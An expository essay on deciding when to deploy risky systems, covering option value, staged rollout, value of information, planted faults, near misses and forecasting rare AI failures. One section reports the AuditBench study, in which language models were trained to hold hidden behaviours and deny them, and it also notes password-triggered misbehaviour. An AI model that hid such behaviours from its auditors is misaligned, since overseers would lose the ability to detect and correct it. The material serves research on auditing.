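Deploying now has an expected gain of 405,000 units in each period, or 810,000 in total. If the company waits, it earns nothing in the first period. In the second, it has a 95% chance of learning that the system is safe and gaining 900,000, which is worth an expected 855,000. So it should wait, even though deploying at once has a positive expected value. Without the laboratory's report, waiting would be worth only 405,000 units. The report therefore adds 450,000 units to the value of waiting, which is the quasi-option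 value.

If the company could withdraw the system after a bad report, deploying now would be worth 1,260,000 units and there would be no reason to wait. Being unable to withdraw it lowers the highest hazard probability at which the company should deploy from about 9% to just under 5%. The company compares only averages, so this caution doesn't come from a dislike of risk. Dixit and Pindyck later developed a similar theory for business investment, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, discusses how the two theories are related.

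The laboratory reports on time whether or not anyone uses the system. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning" and points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it. But if people can learn about a danger only by using the system, a company will learn nothing about it by waiting.

### Learning by using the system

*Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) studies users who learn about a new machine only by running it. It mentions lithium-ion batteries, which aircraft makers wanted because they are lighter than nickel-cadmium ones. After a series of incidents in which lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium for its A350.

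In the simplest version of the model, the new machines are either all good or all bad. A good machine never breaks down, while a bad one breaks down *λ* times a year on average, and each breakdown costs *h*. The old machine costs *s* a year, which is less than the average cost of running a bad new one. A single breakdown proves that the new machines are bad, so everyone goes back to the old kind permanently.

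Users become steadily more confident in the machines as long as none breaks down. If a bad machine fails once a year on average, each machine-year without a breakdown divides the odds that the machines are bad by about 2.7. A user who starts with a 40% probability that they are bad is at about 20% after a year without a breakdown. If two such users each run a machine and share their results, both are at about 8% after that year.

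Now suppose *N* users cooperate, and all of them run the new machine until one breaks down. If the machines are good, this costs them nothing. If the machines are bad, they eventually pay for a breakdown and then pay *s* a year each from then on. With a discount rate of *r*, this plan is cheaper than staying with the old machine if the probability that the machines are bad is below

(*r* + *Nλ*)*s* ÷ [(*rh* + *Ns*)*λ*].

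With the values Keller and Rady use for their graphs (*r* = 1, *s* = 2, *h* = 8 and *λ* = 1), a user who looked only at immediate costs would try the new machine if the probability that it is bad was below 25%. A user who also counted the value of learning would try it below 40%. Two cooperating users would try it below 50%, because they share the cost of finding out and both benefit from the answer.

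Self-interested users have a reason to let somebody else go first, but in this model they still experiment more than one user alone would. With the same figures, two such users start at about 46%. If one user's machine runs for a while without breaking down, the other user becomes more willing to join in, and the second machine then produces more information. If good machines also break down occasionally, one breakdown may not end the experiment, and Keller and Rady no longer have a simple formula for the cut-off.

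The formula also shows that learning helps little when disasters are rare. If breakdowns are a hundred times rarer and a hundred times more expensive, a bad machine costs the same on average, but the cut-off for a single user falls from 40% to 25.2%, barely above the 25% for a user who ignores learning. A bad machine now fails about once a century, so the user doesn't expect to discover that the machine is bad soon enough for the knowledge to be worth much.

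### How fast may use grow?

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, work out how much further use is justified after a period without failures. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a probability that the system has no faults. Before each extension, the company must reach a specified level of confidence that the system will not fail during it.

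Let *P* be the prior probability that the system is faultless, and suppose the company wants to extend use by *k* times the past number of demands. The worst prior puts the remaining 1 − *P* on a single failure probability. Write *y* for the chance that a system with that failure probability would have produced the clean record so far. The chance of at least one failure during the extension is then

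(1 − *P*)(*y* − *y*ᵏ⁺¹) ÷ [*P* + (1 − *P*)*y*].

If *y* is close to 0, the record has practically ruled such a system out. If *y* is close to 1, the system fails so rarely that it will probably get through the extension too. The chance of failure during the extension is highest between these extremes, and with *P* = 0.9 and *k* = 3 it peaks at about 4.9%, when *y* is 0.62. So an assessor who is 90% confident that the system is faultless, and who requires 95% confidence that the extension will bring no failure, may extend use by three times past experience.

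In the running example, 10,000 clean demands justify 30,000 more. If those are clean too, the total of 40,000 justifies another 120,000, and further clean stages can bring the total to 160,000 and then 640,000. The first extension is worthwhile if the company stops at the first failure. It has at least a 95.1% chance of gaining 30,000 units and at most a 4.9% chance of losing 100,000, so the expected gain is at least 23,600 units.

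The company takes a risk of up to 5% three times on the way to 640,000 demands. In the worst case, the chance of at least one failure along the way is about 9.3%, not 15%, because all of the risk comes from the 10% chance that the system has a fault.

That figure would be the same if the company had handed over all 630,000 further demands at once. Stages help by limiting how many demands the system handles before anyone can react. Suppose the system fails once in 10,000 demands and the company learns of failures only when it reviews a completed stage. After a first extension of 30,000 demands, it would expect to find about three failures and could stop there. Without stages, it would expect 63 failures and a loss of 6.3 million units. If the system handled one demand at a time and the company noticed every failure immediately, it could stop after the first failure with or without stages.

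How long an extension lasts depends on how fast use is growing. If the fleet stays the same size, one year without a failure justifies three more. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time, so it quadruples when the elapsed time doubles, and one year without a failure justifies only one more. For a fleet growing this way, the safe period is √(*k* + 1) − 1 times the time elapsed.

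If use doubles every three months, the safe period is always about six months, however long the system has run without a failure, so the company must be able to review the evidence and stop within that time. A sudden expansion can also shorten the period. In an example from Bishop and colleagues with *k* = 5, a fourfold rise in production after five years cuts the safe period from 7.2 years to 4.5.

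The method works best for something like a driverless truck in a mine, where the surroundings are simple and a safety monitor might be faultless. Bishop and colleagues don't claim this for cars on public roads, where they suggest starting from confidence that the failure probability is very low and relying on the method only for early trials. In their example, a developer is 80% confident that its cars cause at most one accident per 100 million kilometres and requires 90% confidence of no accident. The developer could run one car for a month, then three, then nine. The nine could continue for about another 4.3 months.

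Even an acceptably safe fleet of cars will eventually have accidents. The basic method cannot account for them, because a single failure proves that the system was not faultless and removes all the confidence based on that assumption.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, hypothesise that aircraft certification in effect already works this way. An aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime, but only about a thousand test flights before certification, which is far too few to support confidence about the whole lifetime. It may be enough for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying, and experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six. They proposed asking certifiers whether they found this account plausible.

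### Who takes the risk in the early stages?

Three times zero is zero, so the formula cannot justify the first demand, whose safety has to rest on something other than a record of use. In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the safety engineer Philip Koopman objects that developers of driverless cars use a first stretch of accident-free testing to argue that more testing is safe enough. He holds that this exposes other road users to undue risk, as do arguments that a car is "probably perfect". The outline of the talk, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), calls "safety testing" without a driver unsafe.

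The arithmetic partly supports this objection. Capping the chance of a failure at 5% per stage allows far more danger per mile when the stages are short. If the next stage is 30,000 miles, a 5% chance of a death amounts to one death per 600,000 miles, about 150 times the American rate for human drivers. If it is 30 million miles, the limit is one death per 600 million miles, less than a sixth of the human rate. The cars may be much safer than the limit in both cases. But people who share the road with the first few cars have a weaker guarantee than people who share it with later ones, and nobody asked the first group whether they accept it.

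Koopman suggests expanding use based on the safety case, the full documented argument for safety, instead of on accident-free miles alone. A developer could also keep a trained driver in the car until that argument is strong enough. The conservative method is compatible with this, since its prior confidence has to come from such evidence. The two sides disagree about how much confidence a developer can honestly claim at the start and how much danger it may impose on strangers to learn more.

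Koopman says phased deployment of software updates has the same problem, because the first cars to receive an update are testing it on the public. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* also objects to judging safety only by total harm. Cars that block fire engines or drive past stopped school buses may have injured nobody so far, but these incidents are still a legitimate reason for concern, and counting only injuries during a stage would miss them.

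Keeping the cars off the road can also lead to more deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a scenario in which the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and become about 90% safer by 2035, saving about 1.1 million lives by 2070. This is a strong argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't answer Koopman, because it assumes that the first cars are safer than human drivers, which the early stages are supposed to establish.

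### Starting small without a prior

Bishop and colleagues' method needs a prior probability that the system is faultless. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), the economist Manski proposes a way to introduce an innovation in stages without such a prior. His method, which he calls *adaptive diversification*, applies minimax regret and repeats the calculation whenever new results arrive.

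Manski explains the idea with an imaginary disease, x-pox, that kills everyone who goes untreated. There are two treatments, but only one works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. Giving everybody the same treatment saves either the whole population or nobody, while giving each treatment to half the population certainly saves half. If people fall ill in two waves, dividing the first wave also reveals which treatment works, so everyone in the second wave can be saved.

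For a new option whose result could lie anywhere between a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U*, when the old option is known to give *W*, the share that should get the new option is

(*U* − *W*) ÷ (*U* − *L*).

After 10,000 clean demands in the running example, *L* is −19, *U* is 1 and *W* is 0, which gives the same 5% share as before. Suppose 100,000 demands arrive each month. The system handles 5,000 in the first month, raising the clean record to 15,000 and the share to 7.5%. If nothing fails, the record then grows by half each month, and the system handles every demand after eight months. If the system fails once in the first 100,000 demands, even the best case is worse than holding, so the share drops to zero.

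Manski gives an example about a summer course that prepares pupils for high school. The district knows that pupils complete 2.7 grades on average without the course, but at first knows only that the average with it is between 0 and 4. The rule assigns 32.5% of pupils to the course. As results come in over the next four years, the share rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and then 100%.

A company that follows maxmin, which compares options by their worst cases, would wait for other evidence. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that, in a class of problems where data cannot fully settle which treatment is better, maxmin selects the existing treatment regardless of the data. In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, Manski warns that favouring the existing policy can prevent a society from ever learning what an innovation is worth.

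The rule chooses each year's share to minimise the largest regret for that year's pupils, so it doesn't require the first pupils to make a sacrifice for later ones. The learning is a by-product. This partly answers Koopman's worry about using people as test subjects. But some people still get the worse treatment, and they may object that others in the same position were treated differently. Manski replies that they all had the same chance beforehand, as with random tax audits or jury service. Manski (2008) adds in *Adaptive partial policy innovation* that large fixed costs can also make it wrong to divide people between the two options.

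The company still has to choose the limits *L* and *U*. In the running example, these depend on the number *s* in Walley's model, which the evidence doesn't determine. And dividing the demands limits the harm only if a failure on one demand doesn't affect the others. Manski gives carbon emissions as a case where the harm can't be limited this way, because households and firms all share one climate even if governments apply different rules to them.

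### Does the chance to learn favour going faster or slower?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a new technology that raises economic growth but may turn out to be harmful. In their model, if a disaster comes, some industries that have adopted the technology will be unable to stop using it. An industry should adopt it when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. That loss depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance that the industry can't switch back, and the damage if it can't.

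The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely it thinks one is. The best plan is therefore to start with the industries where the damage would be smallest and add others as confidence grows. The working paper *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) gives an example in which the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming arrives after twenty years on average. Twenty years without a disaster lower the probability to about 8%. The example also assumes that half of all industries would be unable to switch back. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years.

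If the technology grows faster, adoption takes almost 60 years. It is slower because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because the future gains are so large that a short delay hardly reduces them. Acemoglu and Lensman caution that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. They find that companies which pay for only part of the damage will adopt the technology too fast. One remedy is to keep the technology out of the industries where it could do most harm until the risk of a disaster has fallen far enough.

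In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objects that this model assumes society learns about harms just as fast if nobody uses the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". If harm can be discovered only through use, slow adoption delays both the harm and its discovery, and faster adoption may be better.

Suppose the running example again has two equal periods, and a laboratory has a 50% chance of finding the hazard if it is present. Or suppose only use can reveal the hazard, and the chance of finding it equals the share of demands the system handles in the first period. The table gives the best share for that period in each case.

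| Hazard probability | Can the company reduce use later? | Nothing to learn | Laboratory | Learning only through use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8% | No | 100% | 0% | 57.5% |
| 10% | Yes | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | No | 0% | 0% | 45% |

If there were nothing to learn, the company would deploy fully at a hazard probability of 8% and hold off at 10%. If it can reduce use later and can learn only by using the system, it should deploy fully at any probability below about 17%. It then accepts the expected loss in the first period to find out whether the hazard is real. If it cannot reduce use later, learning through use makes it more careful at 8% and bolder at 10%, so in both cases it deploys on part of the demands.

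In this example, the laboratory never speeds up deployment, because someone who can learn without using the system has no reason to take a risk to learn. If the company cannot reduce use later, even the optimist waits when the laboratory is available. Acemoglu and Lensman found the same result, as did Arrow and Fisher.

The two papers therefore differ less on caution than on where information comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman think people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is in wide use. They accept that early adoption might speed up learning but might also increase the risk. Gans thinks laboratories are good at finding direct effects but may miss harms that arise as people change their behaviour. For instance, a new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once everyone uses it.

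The sensible pace of deployment can therefore differ between two dangers of the same system. If engineers can reproduce a fault on a test bench, they should do that first. If a harm depends on how millions of people respond, a test bench won't reveal it, and limited use may be the only way to discover it. This argument for going faster depends heavily on being able to reverse course if a harm appears. By then, Gans notes, developers may have invested so much in one design that switching to a safer one is difficult or impossible. Gans therefore recommends supporting several designs, even if one dominates the market.

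### When stages don't help

Staged deployment works if failures appear while use is still limited, people notice and survive them, and the system and its use stay the same. For many dangers, at least one of these conditions doesn't hold.

Some harms take years to become visible. If a harm appears five years after use and total use quadruples every year, only about one in a thousand recorded demands is old enough for the harm to have appeared. A company with 10 million clean demands would therefore have evidence about this harm from only about 10,000 of them. By the time the first harm came to light, the company would already have caused nearly all the others. Slower growth helps because a larger share of the record is old enough to show the harm.

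Later stages also tend to differ from earlier ones. Bishop and colleagues require future demands to be like past ones, and warn that a single test car cannot sample all the regions where a fleet will drive. The first users of a product are often volunteers who know its limits. Suppose the system fails only on one kind of demand, 1% of the time, and that 1 in 1,000 of these users' demands is of that kind. Their failure probability is then 1 in 100,000, which is the break-even point. If such demands make up 5% of ordinary use, the failure probability there is 50 times as high. Attackers may also ignore a system until enough people depend on it to make an attack worthwhile.

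The system changes between stages, often because developers use each stage to improve it. For example, AI developers who release a model to a few users first may release an altered version to everyone else. The first version's record is then evidence that the new version is safe only to the extent that there is reason to believe the change did not make it more dangerous.

A danger that arises only at full scale is even harder to detect in a staged deployment. Suppose two driverless cars of the same make can block a junction because each waits for the other to move. If 5% of cars are of that make, only 1 in 400 encounters between two cars involves two of them, compared with every encounter if all cars are. A failure that needed a hundred such cars at one junction would practically never happen in a trial at 5%, so the probability of detecting it could be close to zero even after millions of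 trips.

Sometimes a company can deploy a system fully in one small area, for example by supplying every car in one town instead of one car in twenty across the country. This better tests how the cars affect one another, but the town's residents bear all the risk. It doesn't work if the danger depends on the size of the whole system, as when every bank in a country relies on the same software and all react to the same news at once.

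Deploying in stages helps least when the first failure is final. In the basic running example, a failure costs 100,000 units and shows the company that it should stop, but in the terminal variant nobody is left to learn from it. Small-scale use could still help if it made the failure smaller, just as people may survive a leak from a small tank but not one from a large tank. Starting with 5% of demands offers no such protection if the first failure can spread without limit.

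Smaller stages don't solve this. If a company is 90% confident, as before, that the system is faultless, and requires 99.9% confidence that each stage will pass without a failure, it can extend use by less than 3% at a time. Going from 10,000 demands to 640,000 would then take more than 160 stages instead of three. Each stage would carry a risk of at most 0.1%, but the worst-case risk of a failure during the whole expansion would still be about 9.3%, because the company would continue after every clean stage and stop only when a failure occurred. The extra stages reduce that risk only if the company uses the time to gather other kinds of evidence and is willing to stop because of it before any failure occurs.

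## What evidence would change the decision?

A company that deploys in stages and stops only after a failure ignores most of what it could find out. It could also test its inspectors, count near misses or study how the system works. These checks take time and money, so the company should first ask whether any result would change its decision.

### When is a test worth paying for?

The *value of information* is how much better someone does, on average, by deciding after seeing a result instead of before. For a company that compares only averages, this is also the most it should pay for the result. For someone who dislikes risk, the two amounts can differ, as *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains. According to Stanford's *Value-of-Information*, information that will not change the decision has no value.

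In the two-value version of the running example, where deploying either gains 0.9 units per demand or loses 9, a company that gives the hazard a 10% probability holds, because break-even is about 9%. Suppose it can buy a test with detection probability *d* and no false alarms, and plans to deploy if the test finds nothing. On average this plan earns

0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × (1 − *d*) × 9 = 0.9*d* − 0.09

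units per demand, which is above zero only if *d* is above 10%. A test with a detection probability of 50% is worth 0.36 units for each later demand, or 360,000 units over a million demands. A test with a detection probability of 5% is worth nothing, because the company would hold whatever the result.

A company that starts at 5% is already willing to deploy. The test is worth 0.45*d* units per demand to it, so even a weak test has some value, because it might find the hazard and prevent a mistake. Weak tests can also be worth running together. Two tests that each detect the hazard 6% of the time, and miss it independently, have a combined detection probability of 11.6%. Together they are useful to the company that starts at 10%, although neither would be worth anything to it alone.

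More clean tests of the same kind often have no value by this standard. If every test took place on a clear day and the remaining worry is fog, tests on another million clear days have zero probability of detecting the problem. Further clean tests also have no value to a company that follows maxmin with a vacuous prior, because of belief inertia. The company needs a different kind of observation in both cases, although under the vacuous prior a reason to exclude some of the probabilities would also work.

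### Planted faults

The company can measure how good its inspectors are by giving them something to find. In *error seeding*, a method that Mills proposed for software, someone hides known faults in a program and counts how many the testers discover. Farr (1983), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, gives the calculation. If someone plants *n* faults and the testers find *r* faults, of which *k* are planted, the estimated number of real faults is

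*n*(*r* − *k*) ÷ *k*.

Suppose the testers find 40 of 50 planted faults and 20 real ones. If they found the same share of the real faults, 80%, there were 25 real faults in total, and five remain. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by releasing tagged animals and counting how many of the next catch have tags.

If the testers find no real faults, this formula gives an estimate of zero even if they found only one of fifty planted faults. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) has a more useful formula for this case. Once the testers have found all *S* planted faults and no real one, the confidence that there are no real faults is *S*/(*S* + 1). A real fault as easy to find as the planted ones would be equally likely to turn up at any point in the search, so the chance that it comes last is 1/(*S* + 1). Finding all of 19 planted faults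 and no real ones therefore gives 95% confidence.

The company at 10% needs much less than this, because it only has to know that the detection probability is above 10%. A test with 20 planted faults can be more useful for that than a million clear-day demands. If its inspectors find five of the 20, that is already good evidence, since inspectors with a detection probability of 10% would find five or more only about 4% of the time.

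All this assumes that planted faults are as easy to find as real ones. Farr calls this the method's biggest drawback and says nobody can check the assumption, especially late in development, when testers have removed the easy errors and only subtle ones remain. If inspectors find 90% of planted faults but would find only 5% of real ones, a clean inspection lowers the hazard's probability from 10% to 9.5%, not to the 1.1% that the assumption implies, and the company should still hold off on deploying.

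Farr also describes a method that needs no planted faults. Two teams search the same program separately. If the first finds 20 faults, the second finds 24, and 16 are on both lists, then the second team found 80% of the first team's faults. This suggests that its 24 faults are about 80% of the total, which would be 30. But the estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same faults, and the method gives no estimate if neither team finds any. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) expresses doubt that anyone could ensure that faults planted in a neural network are as hard to find as real ones.

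People also search less well when they don't expect to find anything. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people missed 10% of targets when these were common and 30% to 40% or more when they were rare. In a simulated baggage check cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. An exercise with a planted fault in every second item will therefore make inspectors look better than they are at finding rare faults. Planting faults rarely and during ordinary work is better, though collecting enough results then takes longer.

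### Auditing AI models with planted behaviours

AI researchers have begun to test their auditing methods like this. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit to it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58% when it also had the most useful extra tool.

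Repeating an audit helps less than these averages suggest, because the agent found some behaviours almost always and others almost never. If every run instead had an independent 35.5% chance of success, five runs would find the behaviour 89% of the time. With chat alone, the agent recognised an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but rarely noticed when a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. For this second behaviour, changing the method was more useful than repeating it would have been. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

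Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models, averaging 51.3% across the tools for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest. If a real hazard were as easy to find as the behaviours in the hardest group, a clean audit would lower its probability from 10% to 8%, just enough to justify deploying. If it were a third as likely to be found, the company should still hold off. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. Because every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, the results also don't show how often the agent would accuse a harmless model.

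*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that may help auditors find a behaviour when nobody knows what triggers it. Auditors retrain a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples, which can make the model show a planted behaviour without the trigger. It has worked in controlled settings, but nobody has yet compared it thoroughly with other ways of auditing.

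Planted faults are most useful for testing whether people would recognise a failure. They provide little evidence about dangers that arise only at full scale, or about kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

### Near misses

Many accidents require several things to go wrong at once, and each of those usually happens more often than the accident. Suppose an accident in the running example requires both a main safeguard and a backup to fail, and the backup catches nine problems out of ten. The main safeguard then fails once in 1,000 demands if the hazard is present and once in 100,000 if it is absent.

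If the main safeguard never fails in 10,000 demands, the probability of the hazard falls from 10% to about 6 in a million. Knowing only that no accident occurred would lower it to just 4%. If the safeguard instead fails three times and the backup works each time, the probability rises to about 85%. Someone who counts only accidents would see none, still arrive at 4%, and deploy.

NASA made a similar mistake before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. On earlier flights, gas had eroded some of the rings or blown past them, but the shuttles came back safely and officials took this as evidence that it was safe to fly again. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, argues in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the erosion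 showed something was wrong, because the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all.

On one shuttle flight, an O-ring eroded a third of the way to the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment. Officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compares it to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. Although the bridge still stands, it has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. He also notes that if the true risk was not very small, near failures would be expected in a reasonable number of flights, and NASA had seen them. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

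Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that organisations often mistakenly count near misses as successes and so feel safer. A later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and take more risks, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015).

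Estimating the risk of an accident from near misses requires knowing roughly how often they turn into accidents. The figures above assume that the backup catches nine problems out of ten. Nobody at NASA understood why the erosion was worse on some flights than on others, so they could not have supplied such a figure, but they didn't need one to see that the erosion was a bad sign.

Near misses are especially valuable evidence when the people counting them would not survive a failure. They don't help with failures that come without warning, as most software failures do, or with conditions that have never arisen even in part.

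### Are new kinds of failure still appearing?

A system that has never had the feared failure may still have had many smaller ones. Suppose two systems each handle 1,000 sessions with 50 minor failures. In one, the same five problems occur ten times each, while in the other, all 50 problems are different. The second system is more worrying, because testers evidently haven't seen most of the ways it can go wrong.

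The *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953, makes this precise. The chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure is about

(number of kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (number of sessions).

This estimate is 0 for the system with five recurring problems and 5% for the other. It works because any one of the 1,000 sessions could have come last, and that session would have revealed a new kind of failure only if the same kind occurred in no other session, which is true of exactly the kinds seen once.

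Feynman reasoned similarly about the shuttle's main engines, which had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, mostly in the first half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission lasts about 500 seconds, so that is a chance of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, whereas NASA's management claimed 1 in 100,000.

Developers who check the estimate after every testing session and stop as soon as it looks good will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a stopping rule that remains valid however often they check.

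Their rule uses an imaginary gambler who bets that new kinds of failure appear in fewer than, say, 10% of sessions. In a simplified version, the gambler starts with $1. Each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.1, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.1. If new kinds appear in 10% of sessions, this is a fair game, because 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler reaches $20, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is now below 10%. Starting from $1, that takes 32 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure. The actual rule averages over many bet sizes and starting times, so many new failures at the beginning don't ruin the gambler for good.

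Li and colleagues tried the rule on 5,001 real sessions with AI coding agents and sorted the failures into 538 kinds. The chance of meeting a new kind of failure started at about 15% and fell slowly. With a threshold of 10%, the rule stopped after 3,045 sessions on average. They also tried a cheaper AI judge, which correctly judged whether a session had failed 82% of the time. With this judge, one version of the rule needed 896 reliable labels, about 70% fewer, but 8,943 sessions.

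The rule assumes that sessions are independent, that testers know how the mix of tasks differs from real use, and that someone can recognise a failure and tell whether it is new. It also does not account for how serious a failure is. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no method based on sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if a failure too rare to detect could do unlimited damage. The rule of three still applies, so a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would again require about 300,000 sessions without a new kind of failure.

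The estimate is still useful for judging a safety argument. Weinberg objected that reactor analysts could not prove they had thought of every failure mode. If new kinds of minor failure keep appearing at a steady rate, the developers' list of failure modes is clearly incomplete, and they should put less trust in any argument based on it. Weinberg's objection is weaker if new kinds have almost stopped appearing, at least for the conditions the developers have tried.

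### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

An AI model that answers a question safely once might still give a dangerous answer one time in 10,000. Testers can estimate that chance by asking the question repeatedly or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to particular answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such estimates in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures in a deployment much larger than the test.

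One way to forecast rare failures is to estimate the probability of a bad answer for each test query, then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities to show how the worst case grows with the number of queries. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries gets a bad answer about once in 9 million tries, and the worst of 1,000 about once in 3,000. Extending this type of curve gives a rate of about 2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 14% for the worst of 100,000. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no bad answers.

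Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. An error of that size would not usually put the company on the wrong side of break-even in the two-value example, where the possible failure probabilities of 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 are each a factor of ten from it. Across all their settings, the forecasts of the worst case were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones.

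One can also forecast the chance that a deployment includes at least one very risky query, meaning one above a chosen level of risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by applying the ruin argument's formula to the share of queries above that level. If that share is 1 in 100,000, a deployment of 100,000 queries has a 63% chance of including at least one.

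These forecasts are meant for failures too rare to appear in a practical test. They assume that the queries in use will resemble those in the test, and that nobody studies the model's answers to improve an attack. Jones and colleagues checked them only for deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test. The forecasts also require the feared failure to be an extreme version of something visible in ordinary cases. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a particular password, queries without the password may give no hint of it, and the forecast will be wrong however well its curve fits the test results.

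### Knowing how the failure would happen

NASA had also fitted a curve, to O-ring erosion. Its model used sound physics to calculate how much the gas heated the ring, but the rest was a formula chosen to fit the data. Measurements ranged from half to twice what the curve predicted, so the next erosion could easily have been twice the prediction. Feynman wrote that there was "nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer". Jones and colleagues at least checked their curves against queries they had not used to fit them. But people can't know when a curve will stop applying unless they understand what produces the numbers.

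Knowing a system's physical limits sometimes rules out a failure altogether. If people fear that a robot arm will crush someone, engineers can fit a motor too weak to do so. No software fault can then cause that injury, so the engineers don't have to search the software for one. They still have to check that the motor is weak enough, which takes an afternoon.

A mathematical proof can exclude a failure from a program for every possible input, including untested ones. But a proof applies to a description of the system, which may be wrong. Suppose someone proves that a controller never gives a dangerous command as long as one of its two sensors works. The proof doesn't help if frost blocks both. The company now has to doubt the sensors instead of the controller, which is progress if the sensors are easier to test. If the proof's assumptions have a 95% chance of holding, and the hazard has a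 50% probability when they don't, its overall probability is 2.5%, which is low enough to deploy.

Nobody can prove a property that they can't state precisely. It is easy to be precise about "the controller never opens both valves", but not about "the assistant never manipulates anyone". A proof also covers only the failures that someone thought to exclude.

Even when knowledge of a mechanism doesn't exclude a failure, it can help testers decide where to look. In the earlier fog example, the system failed on 1 in 100 foggy demands, and a test of 10,000 randomly chosen demands had a 63% chance of detecting the failure. Once engineers suspect the camera's behaviour in fog, they can test 500 foggy demands instead, which raises the chance of detection to 99.3% with a twentieth of the tests. A clean result would lower the hazard's probability from 10% to less than 0.1%. But if the real trigger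 is snow, the fog test provides no evidence about it.

Learning about failure mechanisms is cheaper before a system is complete. Feynman writes that engineers usually develop aircraft engines by testing the materials, then the parts and then the whole engine, but NASA put the shuttle's main engine together all at once. When cracks appeared in its turbine blades, the cause could have been flawed material, heat or vibration, and finding out by testing whole engines was extremely expensive.

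Examining a language model's internal workings is not yet a reliable substitute for testing it. In *AuditBench*, tools for doing this helped an auditing agent with some of the easier models, in one case raising its success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. But with the models most strongly trained against confessing, the agent did slightly worse on average with these tools than without them. Sometimes a tool turned up a relevant clue, but the agent didn't recognize what it meant.

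### What does holding cost?

The decision also depends on what happens if the company doesn't deploy the system, which is often easier to measure than the hazard. A hospital considering new diagnostic software can review old cases to see how many diagnoses its doctors missed, then run the software on those cases to see how many it would have caught. It can do this even though it can't count the disasters the software might cause.

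If holding loses *c* units per demand, deploying breaks even when the hazard has a probability of

(0.9 + *c*) ÷ 9.9.

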